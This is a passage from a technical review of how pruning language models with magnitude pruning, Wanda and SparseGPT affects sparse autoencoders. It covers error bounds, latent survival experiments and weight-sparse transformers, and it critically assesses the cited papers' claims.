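The output's mean square is 1.0081, so magnitude pruning destroys almost all of it and Wanda less than 1%. Such differences in input size are common in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found that models above about 6 billion parameters have a few coordinates roughly 100 times larger than the rest.

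### Correlated inputs and SparseGPT

Wanda ignores correlations between inputs. When inputs are correlated, adjusting the remaining weights can partly compensate for removing one. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) uses these correlations both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust those that remain.

Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the inputs, $\Sigma_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[u_j u_k]$. If w is one row of W and pruning removes its weight $w_m$, the best adjustment to the row and the mean squared error that remains are

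$$\Delta w = -\frac{w_m}{[\Sigma^{-1}]_{mm}}\, \Sigma^{-1}_{:,m} \qquad\qquad \text{error} = \frac{w_m^2}{[\Sigma^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

The adjustment sets $w_m$ to zero and changes the other weights to compensate. The quantity $1/[\Sigma^{-1}]_{mm}$ is the mean square of the part of input m that no weighted sum of the other inputs can reproduce. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this is the mean square of input m, and the error equals Wanda's score squared, as Sun and colleagues point out.

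If the two inputs in the example have a correlation of 0.8, Wanda still removes the 0.9 weight and causes an error of 0.0081. SparseGPT also removes that weight but raises the other one from 0.5 to 0.536, which reduces the error to 0.0029.

With more inputs, the methods can also choose different weights. Suppose an output has three inputs with weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and each input has an RMS size of 1. Inputs 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9, and input 1 is unrelated to both.

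| Weight removed | Error without adjustment | Error after adjusting the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on input 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 on input 2 | 0.36 | 0.068 |

Magnitude pruning and Wanda both remove the 0.5 weight. SparseGPT removes the 0.6 weight on input 2 and raises the weight on input 3 to 1.14, because input 3 contains most of the information in input 2.

The formulas come from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993. They are exact for removing one weight, but finding the best set of weights to remove from a large layer is computationally infeasible. Even for a given set, every row would need its own matrix inverse, because each row loses different weights. SparseGPT therefore goes through the matrix column by column and adjusts only weights in later columns, so all rows can share the same inverses. It chooses which weights to remove one block of 128 columns at a time,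 so each choice takes earlier adjustments into account. The drawback is that when it removes weights in the last columns, few others remain to compensate. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) instead applies the adjustment in a single pass, without recalculating the inverse after each removal.

Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning could remove only 10% of the weights in Meta's OPT-175B before accuracy suffered, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT could remove 60% with little loss. Sun and colleagues compared all three methods on Meta's LLaMA models with half the weights removed. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks.

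| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 66.3% |

Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT, although it ignores correlations between inputs and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Most of the gain over magnitude pruning therefore seems to come from accounting for how large each input is.

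### From a weight change to SAE error

Gupte and colleagues derive a limit on how much pruning can raise the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on the original model. Let x = Wu be the activation vector that the SAE reads, and f(x) its reconstruction. Pruning changes the weights by ΔW, so the activation becomes

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \delta = \Delta W\, u$$

They assume that the SAE is Lipschitz, meaning that some fixed number L limits how strongly its output can respond to a change in its input:

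$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

The new error vector is the sum of the old error, the shift δ and the change in the reconstruction:

$$x' - f(x') = (x - f(x)) + \delta + (f(x) - f(x'))$$

A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

$$\|x' - f(x')\| \le \|x - f(x)\| + (1 + L)\|\delta\|$$

Squaring this, averaging over inputs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product term gives

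$$\mathbb{E}\|x' - f(x')\|^2 \le E_0 + 2(1+L)\sqrt{E_0\,\varepsilon^2} + (1+L)^2\varepsilon^2$$

$E_0$ is the SAE's mean squared error before pruning, and the perturbation energy $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2$ is the mean squared size of the shift. In the factor 1 + L, the 1 accounts for the change in the vector to be reconstructed, and the L accounts for the reconstruction, which may also move, possibly in the wrong direction. The middle term covers the case in which the old and new errors point the same way and reinforce each other. The right-hand side is a perfect square, so taking square roots shows that pruning raises the RMS error by at most (1 + L)ε.

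The perturbation energy depends on the weight change and the inputs together:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top) = \sum_i \lambda_i \|\Delta W v_i\|^2$$

The $v_i$ are the principal directions of the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the mean square of the inputs along $v_i$. A weight change disturbs the layer's output more along directions in which the inputs are usually large. The errors of 1.0 and 0.0081 in the first example are perturbation energies for a layer with a single output.

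Each pruning method minimizes some version of this quantity. Magnitude pruning replaces Σ with the identity matrix, as if all inputs were uncorrelated and equally large. Wanda keeps only the diagonal of Σ, and SparseGPT approximately minimizes the full expression. The off-diagonal entries matter when pruning removes several weights from one row. In the three-input example, removing both weights of 0.6 without adjustment causes an error of 1.37. If one of them were −0.6, their contributions would mostly cancel and the error would be only 0.07. Wanda's version gives 0.72 in both cases.

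Gupte and colleagues measured the perturbation energy on Gemma 2 2B with half the weights removed:

| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 57.4 | 31.9 | 26.7 |
| 9–17 | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| 18–25 | 53.7 | 26.5 | 25.0 |

The methods rank as the theory predicts in every group of layers.

### How much the bound explains

An upper bound can be far above the actual error. Suppose the SAE's mean squared error is 1 before pruning, the shift has an RMS size of 0.5, and L is 1. The bound then allows the error to rise to 4. But the error stays at 1 if the SAE reproduces the shift exactly, and it rises only to 1.25 if the reconstruction doesn't change and the shift is uncorrelated with the old error.

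A smaller perturbation energy therefore lowers the upper bound on the error but does not guarantee a smaller error. In Gupte and colleagues' results, for example, SparseGPT had a lower perturbation energy than Wanda in all three groups of layers, yet the SAEs had a higher mean squared error after SparseGPT in all three.

The bound also can't account for the size of the differences. In layers 9–17, magnitude pruning raised the SAEs' mean squared error by 1.24 and Wanda by 0.16, a ratio of nearly 8, although the perturbation energies differ by a factor of only 2.2. Gupte and colleagues suggest that the squared and middle terms amplify the difference, but doubling $\varepsilon^2$ doubles the squared term and raises the middle term by only about 41%, so the increase the bound allows can at most double.

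Part of the problem is that the formula for $\varepsilon^2$ applies to one linear layer whose output goes straight to the SAE. The SAEs in these experiments read the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of the model adds its output. By layer 12, this sum contains shifts from all the earlier pruned layers, each of which also alters the inputs to later layers. The inequality still holds if δ is the total shift, but the energy of that shift may differ from the sum of the single-layer energies.

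This may be why the middle layers have the lowest measured energy but the worst overall damage in tests by Gupte and colleagues, who attribute the damage to shifts accumulated from earlier layers. Accumulation alone would damage the late layers even more, because more pruned layers come before them. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on earlier ones, but acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain the pattern.

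A low reconstruction error after pruning is also weak evidence that the model has kept its features, because the SAE is reconstructing the altered activations. If pruning removed every weight in the layer, x' would be zero on every input. The perturbation energy would equal the mean square of the original activations, but the SAE could still have a low error if it reconstructed zero well.

### Where the SAE is discontinuous

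A ReLU SAE satisfies the Lipschitz assumption because a latent's activation is zero at the moment it switches on or off. A JumpReLU latent jumps between zero and its threshold, and a top-k latent jumps between zero and the cutoff, so no finite Lipschitz constant L works for all inputs to these SAEs. This problem applies to the main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, which use SAEs from Gemma Scope. These are JumpReLU SAEs, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), an earlier paper that also tests pruning of the SAE itself.

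Suppose the top-k SAE with k = 2 and pre-activations of 3.0, 2.2, 2.1, 0.4 and −1.0 has the same encoder and decoder direction for each latent, and these directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Shifting the input by about 0.07 can make the second and third pre-activations equal at 2.15. A tiny further shift can then make the third latent replace the second, which moves the reconstruction by 2.15 × √2, or about 3.04.

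Away from such points, the bound holds with a local value of L. As long as the same latents stay selected, the SAE is just a linear map plus a constant, and L is the most that this map can stretch a vector. For a top-k SAE with positive activations, the selection cannot change if

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{a_i - a_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

for every selected latent i and unselected latent j, where $a_i$ is the pre-activation and $w_i$ the encoder row. In the example, the limit is 0.1/√2, or 0.07. For JumpReLU, the distance of each pre-activation from its threshold, divided by the length of the encoder row, sets the limit. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) gives a similar result for another kind of sparse representation, again only for shifts below a radius that varies with the input.

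The bound also holds at the jumps because it applies to the error, not the reconstruction itself. When the second and third latents swap places, the reconstruction jumps, but the size of the error stays the same because the SAE goes from missing 2.15 along one direction to missing 2.15 along the other.

When pruning shifts an activation from $x$ to $x' = x + \delta$, a top-k SAE's reconstruction error grows by at most $\|\delta\|$ if the SAE always finds the best reconstruction its decoder allows with k latents. The reconstruction $f(x)$ is still available for $x'$, at a distance of at most $\|x - f(x)\| + \|\delta\|$, and the best reconstruction of $x'$ can't be worse. This argument needs no Lipschitz assumption. Real SAEs have overlapping directions and don't always find the best reconstruction, so their error can jump. The bound then needs an extra term for how much the SAE's error on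 $x'$ exceeds that of the best reconstruction.

JumpReLU lacks this protection because its number of active latents isn't fixed. If a latent drops below its threshold θ and its direction is orthogonal to the others, the squared error jumps by θ². The inequality holds again if we add the sizes of all such jumps between x and x' to its right-hand side. Small shifts push few inputs across a threshold, so the jumps add little to the average error, though they can be large for individual inputs.

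### How close real SAEs are to a change of selection

A swap replaces one latent with another even when the error stays the same, so it can still affect anyone who relies on particular latents. Swaps can be frequent. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proved that in a top-k layer with random weights, the shift needed to change the selection shrinks as the layer gets wider. They wanted this property because frequent jumps make it harder for attackers to use gradients to find inputs that fool a network. SAE dictionaries are very wide, but their weights are not random, so the proof does not directly cover them.

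*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested how setting one latent to zero in an SAE at one layer affects the SAE at the next, using trained SAEs from three small Pythia models. Across five public pairs of top-k SAEs, this changed which latents the second SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Their activations typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as their pre-activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the crossing latents accounted for only 5% of the change. Reducing a latent by 10% instead of removing it changed the top-k selection in only 19–25% of cases.

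Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that more inputs were close to a swap when k was larger. In their top-k SAEs trained on GPT-2, the last selected and first unselected pre-activations differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128. When they paraphrased the text, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff switched off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

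The 54% figure probably overstates the problem, because a swap matters less at high k. The cutoff is lower, so the jump is smaller. Huang and colleagues note that the cutoff is often negative, in which case the ReLU sets both latents to zero anyway. At small k, fewer inputs are near a swap, but each swap causes a larger jump.

A shift caused by pruning can push latents across the same cutoffs, although neither experiment involved pruning. Perturbation energy can't predict how often this happens, because it measures the average size of the shift, not how close each latent is to its cutoff.

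### What pruning limits

Pruning fixes the number of non-zero weights, but none of the three methods counts features or limits how many the model represents. The number of non-zero weights can be very different from the number of features. A layer that copies its 768 inputs to 768 outputs needs only 768 non-zero weights out of 589,824, or 0.13%, and it passes on every feature it receives. Removing one of those weights deletes a coordinate and any feature represented only in that coordinate.

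Unstructured pruning also leaves the number of dimensions in the activation vector unchanged, so the upper limit on total capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, stays the same. Structured pruning can lower that limit by removing whole neurons. Frantar and Alistarh note that structured pruning is much harder to do without losing accuracy. In their example, researchers could easily remove 90% of an image classifier's individual weights but struggled to remove more than half when they had to delete whole columns.

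None of the three rules does much to protect rare features. Magnitude pruning uses no data, while Wanda and SparseGPT use averages over a small sample. If each of the 128 passages has 2,048 tokens, the sample contains about 262,000 tokens. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens will probably not appear in it, so Wanda and SparseGPT will not count that feature when they score the weights that carry it.

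## What happens to features when a language model has fewer weights

Pruning a language model can remove a feature, or it can leave the feature in place but stop the existing SAE from detecting it. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because researchers mostly look for features through SAEs. To study the effect of having fewer weights, they can run the old SAE on the pruned model, train a new SAE on it, or train a language model that has few weights from the start. In all three cases, the language model has fewer weights and any SAE is left unpruned.

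### Old SAEs on pruned models

Gupte and colleagues took public SAEs trained on four intact models (Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B), pruned the models, and ran the SAEs unchanged on the new activations. Most of their tests use Gemma 2 2B, which has a public SAE for each of its 26 layers. They removed half of the weights by magnitude pruning, Wanda or SparseGPT and did no further training. These are the averages over all 26 layers:

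| Measure | Intact model | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.986 | 0.962 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| SCR | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| TPP | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning cuts SCR by 36% and TPP by 71%, but loss recovered by only 2.4%. Someone who checked only loss recovered would conclude that the SAEs still work. Though that drop is small, the share of the loss that the SAEs fail to recover nearly triples, from 1.4% to 3.8%.

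Loss recovered also stays high because its reference is apparently the pruned model without the SAE. If the reference were the intact model, it would be hard to explain why the score is slightly higher after SparseGPT than on the intact model. So a score near 1 means that inserting the SAE does little further harm to a model already harmed by pruning, but it doesn't show that the model kept its features.

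The falls in SCR and TPP also need careful interpretation, because both measures did badly in Chanin's audit. His noise threshold for TPP is about 0.04 for a single score. Averaging over 26 layers lowers it to roughly 0.04/√26, or 0.008, if the errors in different layers are independent. Magnitude pruning lowers TPP by 0.032, which is well above this threshold. The gap between Wanda and SparseGPT is only 0.0005, too small to distinguish from noise.

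A lower SCR has two possible causes. The model may represent gender less distinctly after pruning, in which case no SAE could isolate it as well as before. Or the model may represent gender just as clearly, but along directions that the old latents no longer match. Training a new SAE on the pruned model would help distinguish these causes, but Gupte and colleagues leave that to future work. An earlier paper by Gupte and colleagues, which also prunes the SAE itself, found that old SAEs did only slightly worse on compressed models than new ones. This suggests that compression damages the model's representations, at least for the measures used there.

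### Wanda does better than the theory predicts

SparseGPT has the lowest perturbation energy of the three methods, so by the theory in the previous section it should do best, but the SAEs mostly did better after Wanda pruning. Reconstruction error was lower with Wanda in 25 of the 26 layers and equal in the other, and SCR was higher with Wanda in 24. Loss recovered was better with SparseGPT in every layer. TPP was better with SparseGPT in 14 layers and with Wanda in 11.

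Gupte and colleagues present their results as confirming the theory and write that the ordering of methods holds without exception across all measures and layers. Their layer-by-layer results contain clear exceptions, even for magnitude pruning. In layers 21 to 23, SCR was higher after magnitude pruning than on the intact model (0.431 against 0.386 in layer 23, for example), and in layers 22 and 23 magnitude pruning had the highest SCR of the three methods. TPP also rose slightly after magnitude pruning in layers 0, 1, 2 and 5, though differences that small on one layer are probably noise.

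These exceptions undermine the finer ranking of pruning methods, but not the broad claim that magnitude pruning does the most harm. Perturbation energy measures how far pruning shifts the activations but not in which direction, and an SAE may work well after one shift and badly after another of the same size. SparseGPT also changes the remaining weights, whereas Wanda leaves them alone. Those changes help the model predict text, but they may move activations in directions that were absent from the SAE's training data. This is only a guess, but comparing the shifts that the two methods cause could test it.

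The other three models give a mixed picture:

| Model | Measure | Intact model | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SCR | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.271 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TPP | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Mistral 7B | SCR | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.362 |
| Mistral 7B | TPP | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Pythia-70M | SCR | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
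| Pythia-70M | TPP | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves like the smaller Gemma model, but magnitude pruning harms it less, lowering the variance explained from 0.888 to 0.851. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate pruning better. On Mistral, SCR hardly changed under any method, while TPP more than halved under magnitude pruning. Public SAEs cover only three of Mistral's layers, so the Mistral averages are less certain. On the tiny Pythia-70M, every method cut SCR by more than half. It is also the only model on which SparseGPT beat Wanda on SCR.

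### Which layers suffer most

Gupte and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B are the most vulnerable to pruning. How well this holds depends on the measure and the pruning method. The table shows how much each score fell, as a percentage of its value on the unpruned model.

| Layers | Method | Variance explained | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Magnitude | 6% | 34% | 31% |
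| 9–17 | Magnitude | 11% | 57% | 79% |
| 18–25 | Magnitude | 13% | 18% | 83% |
| 0–8 | Wanda | 2% | 13% | 30% |
| 9–17 | Wanda | 3% | 21% | 28% |
| 18–25 | Wanda | 1% | 4% | 24% |

SCR falls most in the middle layers with both methods. With magnitude pruning, though, the late layers lose slightly more TPP and more of the variance explained than the middle layers, and their squared error doubles. This would be expected if shifts from earlier layers accumulate, but accumulation would not explain why the late layers hold up better with Wanda and SparseGPT.

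The absorption score improves in the late layers after magnitude pruning, from 0.121 to 0.083, but the pruned model's features are unlikely to be cleaner. The score depends on how much other latents contribute in place of the main ones, so it improves if pruning silences those other latents, even if the main latents are no better than before. Gupte and colleagues' overall sensitivity profile averages absolute percentage changes over eight measures, so it counts improvements like this one as damage.

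They also tried to use the layer pattern. They removed 20% of the weights in the first layers, raised the share steadily to 60% by the middle, and kept it there, for an average of 50%. Compared with removing 50% in every layer, this lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. It fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT, about 30% in both cases. They tested the new schedule only on perplexity, so it may or may not help the SAEs.

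### New SAEs for pruned models

In another set of experiments, researchers pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained new SAEs on the pruned models. They removed up to 60% of the weights with either magnitude pruning or Wanda, and gave each SAE between 9,216 and 18,432 latents. They trained three to five SAEs with different random seeds for most settings.

A new SAE can reconstruct a pruned model's activations better than another SAE reconstructs the original model's activations. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for new SAEs, where lower is better.

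| Model | Intact model | Magnitude, 50% removed | Wanda, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.367 | 0.285 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.409 | 0.439 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.356 | 0.487 | 0.376 |

When Wanda removed 60% of Gemma 3's weights, FVU fell further, to 0.241. Removing most of a small model's weights without retraining is very unlikely to have improved its features. More plausibly, as the researchers also suggest, the pruned model's activations are simpler and so easier to reconstruct. An SAE's error on its own pruned model therefore can't be used to measure what pruning preserved.

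The researchers also ran Google's official SAEs on the Wanda-pruned Gemma models. At 50% sparsity, these SAEs had an FVU below 0.025, about twice their value on the intact models. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gupte and colleagues, who tested the public SAE on the same layer, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and found an FVU of 0.148 after Wanda pruning. The choice of SAE or tokens could explain the difference. A few tokens with very large activations, such as the marker that opens a text, can inflate the total variance and make FVU look very small.

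To find out which latents survive pruning, the researchers compared the decoder columns of an SAE trained on the intact model with those of an SAE trained on the pruned one. They counted a latent as surviving if the second SAE had a column pointing in nearly the same direction. They then sorted the latents into five groups by firing rate. Rare latents survived more often than common ones. The rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −1 in 11 of 17 conditions and −0.8 or lower in 15. With five groups, a correlation of −1 means that survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most common, but it does not measure how much survival fell.

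They conclude that pruning works as a kind of feature selection, which destroys common, generic features and preserves rare, specialised ones. They advise anyone who cares about a particular feature, such as one relevant to safety, to check how often it fires, because rare features are more likely to survive. This would be surprising, because neither pruning method has an obvious way to protect rare features.

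### A possible explanation for the survival of rare latents

The match between rare latents may come from how the SAEs were initialized. An SAE's decoder columns begin as random directions determined by the random seed. If the SAEs for the intact and pruned models started from the same seed, latent 500 in one began as an exact copy of latent 500 in the other. A latent that rarely fires gets few gradient updates, so it may stay close to its initial direction. The two copies would then still match at the end of training, even if neither had learned a feature.

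A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each copy ends with a cosine similarity of c to the shared starting direction, and the two have moved away from it in unrelated directions. Their similarity to each other is then about

$$c \times c = c^2$$

This is 0.81 when c is 0.9 and 0.64 when c is 0.8. By comparison, a random direction in Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.11 to the closest of 9,216 other random directions. Two untrained SAEs would match perfectly if they had the same seed, but hardly match if they had different seeds.

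SAEs stay near their starting point for a long time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance after a tenth of its training, or about 12,200 steps, compared with 86% at the end. At that early point, its decoder columns still had similarities of around 0.8 to their initial directions. The SAEs in the pruning experiments trained for 12,000 to 20,000 steps in total. This comparison is rough because batch sizes and learning rates also affect how far a column moves. Common optimizers also partly compensate for small gradients, so latents that rarely fire may lag behind the others by less than their firing rates suggest.

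In the researchers' own results, only 2–4% of latents matched between SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found much more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with k at 64 and 16,384 latents, changing only the seed. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder columns was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. The 2–4% figure could be lower partly because of a stricter matching rule or shorter training.

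Gerasimov and colleagues also found the opposite pattern for firing rates. Latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, while those that reappeared in at most 5% fired on 0.18%. Latents that fire rarely are therefore harder to reproduce when SAEs don't get their directions from a shared starting point.

Results on artificial data suggest the same thing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on vectors built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The best type, top-k, recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Rare latents in a real SAE are therefore the most likely not to have learned a feature yet.

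None of this proves that a shared seed caused the result. Training the SAE for the pruned model from a different seed would settle the question. If rare latents no longer match more often than common ones, their advantage came from the starting directions. The SAEs would probably need longer training first, because so few latents match between seeds. It would also help to report how far each decoder column moved during training, by firing rate. Until someone runs this control, the advice to rely on rare features surviving is unsafe.

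This problem affects the comparison between pruning methods less, because a shared seed would raise the number of matches for both. Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many latents as magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Two SAEs that start from the same weights will follow similar paths if their training data is similar, so the result probably shows that Wanda changes the activations less than magnitude pruning does, which agrees with Gupte and colleagues. The result is weaker evidence of how many features survive.

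A latent without a match may not mean that a feature was lost either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely reappeared changed direction from seed to seed, but together covered much the same part of the activation space. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. None of these latents would match, yet both SAEs would represent the same information. Pruning could cause similar changes, so a fairer test would also compare the spaces that groups of latents cover.

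### Whether surviving latents matter more

The researchers who matched latents before and after pruning also tested whether the surviving latents have more influence on the language model's output. They switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Condition | Surviving latents | Lost latents |
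|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Intact | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% removed | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Intact | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% removed | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Intact | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% removed | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The two groups differ by at most about 1.2%. The researchers conclude that whether a latent's direction survives is unrelated to how much the model depends on it.

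These numbers are suspicious because they are so large and so similar. Switching off one latent out of thousands should usually change very little, especially if it fires on few tokens. The measurement may include the damage from inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model. That damage would be considerable with FVU near 0.4, and it would be the same whichever latent is switched off. Each latent's own effect would then add little to a large constant, and the two groups would look alike even if one mattered ten times as much. The changes after pruning fit this explanation, since KL divergence and FVU both fell for the two Gemma models and rose for Llama, but three models are weak evidence. Measuring the divergence with the reconstruction inserted and every latent left on would show how much of each number comes from the reconstruction.

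In a related test, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either N latents that reappear across seeds or 4N latents that don't, using more of the second group because those latents are less active. Switching off the reappearing latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. Reappearing across seeds isn't the same as surviving pruning, but the result makes it more likely that the stability of a latent's direction is related to its importance.

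### Training a model with few weights from the start

A language model pruned after training learned its features when it had all its weights. It may have spread each feature over many of them, which would make the features harder to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights at zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, so the models cannot spread a feature widely.

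The models have a design similar to GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. Each training step updates all the weights, then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those largest in magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. This is magnitude pruning repeated at every step, or a top-k rule for weights. The optimizer still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. Latents outside the top k of an SAE receive no gradient, so they can't return this way. All weights can be non-zero when training starts, and the number allowed to be non-zero gradually falls. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

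The models also limit activations, allowing only one in four to be non-zero at the points where a layer reads, computes or writes. This limit is looser than an SAE's and doesn't apply to the residual stream, but residual activations still became sparser as the weights did. Gao and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, which also determines whether features share dimensions in the model of Scherlis and colleagues.

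To see whether such models are easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit. The search learns an on–off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It fixes nodes that are off at their average activation. It minimizes both the task loss and the size of the circuit, measured as the number of edges, or non-zero weights, between its nodes.

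Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the few nodes in a circuit ruined performance on the task, so the model does depend on them.

Some of that 16-fold difference comes from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. Ten nodes connected to ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, and fewer in a sparse one even if the nodes compute the same thing. If circuits in both models were fully connected in this way, a 16-fold cut in edges would correspond to only a four-fold cut in nodes. But a person who wants to understand a circuit has to follow its edges, so counting them isn't unreasonable. The limit on activations may also have helped make the circuits smaller.

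The smallest circuits are simple enough to describe in full. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model's first layer computes two values from the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first value to locate the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, so most of their edges serve other purposes, but a person could still check them all.

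Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment could also make it add one closing bracket too many. Correctly predicting unexpected errors is better evidence that a circuit is understood than giving a latent a plausible label.

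However, the evidence is narrow. The team studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Some nodes with a clear role in a task also responded to other things in ordinary code. Edges in a circuit can't be compared directly with SCR or FVU, so these results don't show how much better a weight-sparse model would do than a pruned one on Gupte and colleagues' tests.

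Weight sparsity also reduces capability. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for each non-zero weight, and the choice of positions encodes information. With 1 million non-zero weights, that choice can encode about 4.7 bits per weight if there are 10 million positions and about 11.4 bits if there are a billion.

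The computer has to store and process the extra places during training. Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and expect that they will never match the most capable models. They tested models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million non-zero weights, and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains an unsolved problem.

For an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues propose training a weight-sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" connecting the two at every layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. The encoder keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values, so a bridge is a kind of top-k SAE whose latents are the activations of another working model. Training also runs hybrids that switch from one model to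 the other partway through the layers, and penalizes them when their predictions differ from the dense model's. Ideally, a researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to test it in the dense one. Gao and colleagues call their results with this method preliminary.

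## Reducing the weights and latents of the sparse autoencoder

Researchers can make the SAE itself smaller instead of pruning the model being studied. They can set individual encoder and decoder weights to zero, delete whole latents, or train the SAE so that fewer latents remain in use.

### Zeroing weights and deleting latents

Unstructured pruning of an SAE barely limits its dictionary. An SAE on Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 weights in each encoder row. If someone removes half of all weights at random, the chance that a given row loses every one of them is

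$$0.5^{2304} \approx 3 \times 10^{-694}$$

If 99% of the weights were removed at random, the chance of a given row losing all its weights would be only about one in 11 billion. At 99.9%, about a tenth of the rows would lose all their weights. Pruning methods don't choose weights at random, but Wanda removes the same share from every encoder row, so no row loses all its weights.

Pruning makes each latent less accurate. Suppose an encoder row's weights are normally distributed and pruning removes the smallest ones. The table shows how similar the pruned row is to the original, and how much the latent's response falls on an input that points along the original row.

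| Weights removed | Cosine similarity to the original row | Fall in response |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.996 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.96 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.66 | 56% |

A JumpReLU latent keeps its old threshold, so if its response weakens, it no longer activates on some inputs that it used to activate on. A top-k SAE still has k active latents, but which of the latents near the cutoff are active may change. Zeroing decoder weights shortens a latent's decoder vector and changes its direction.

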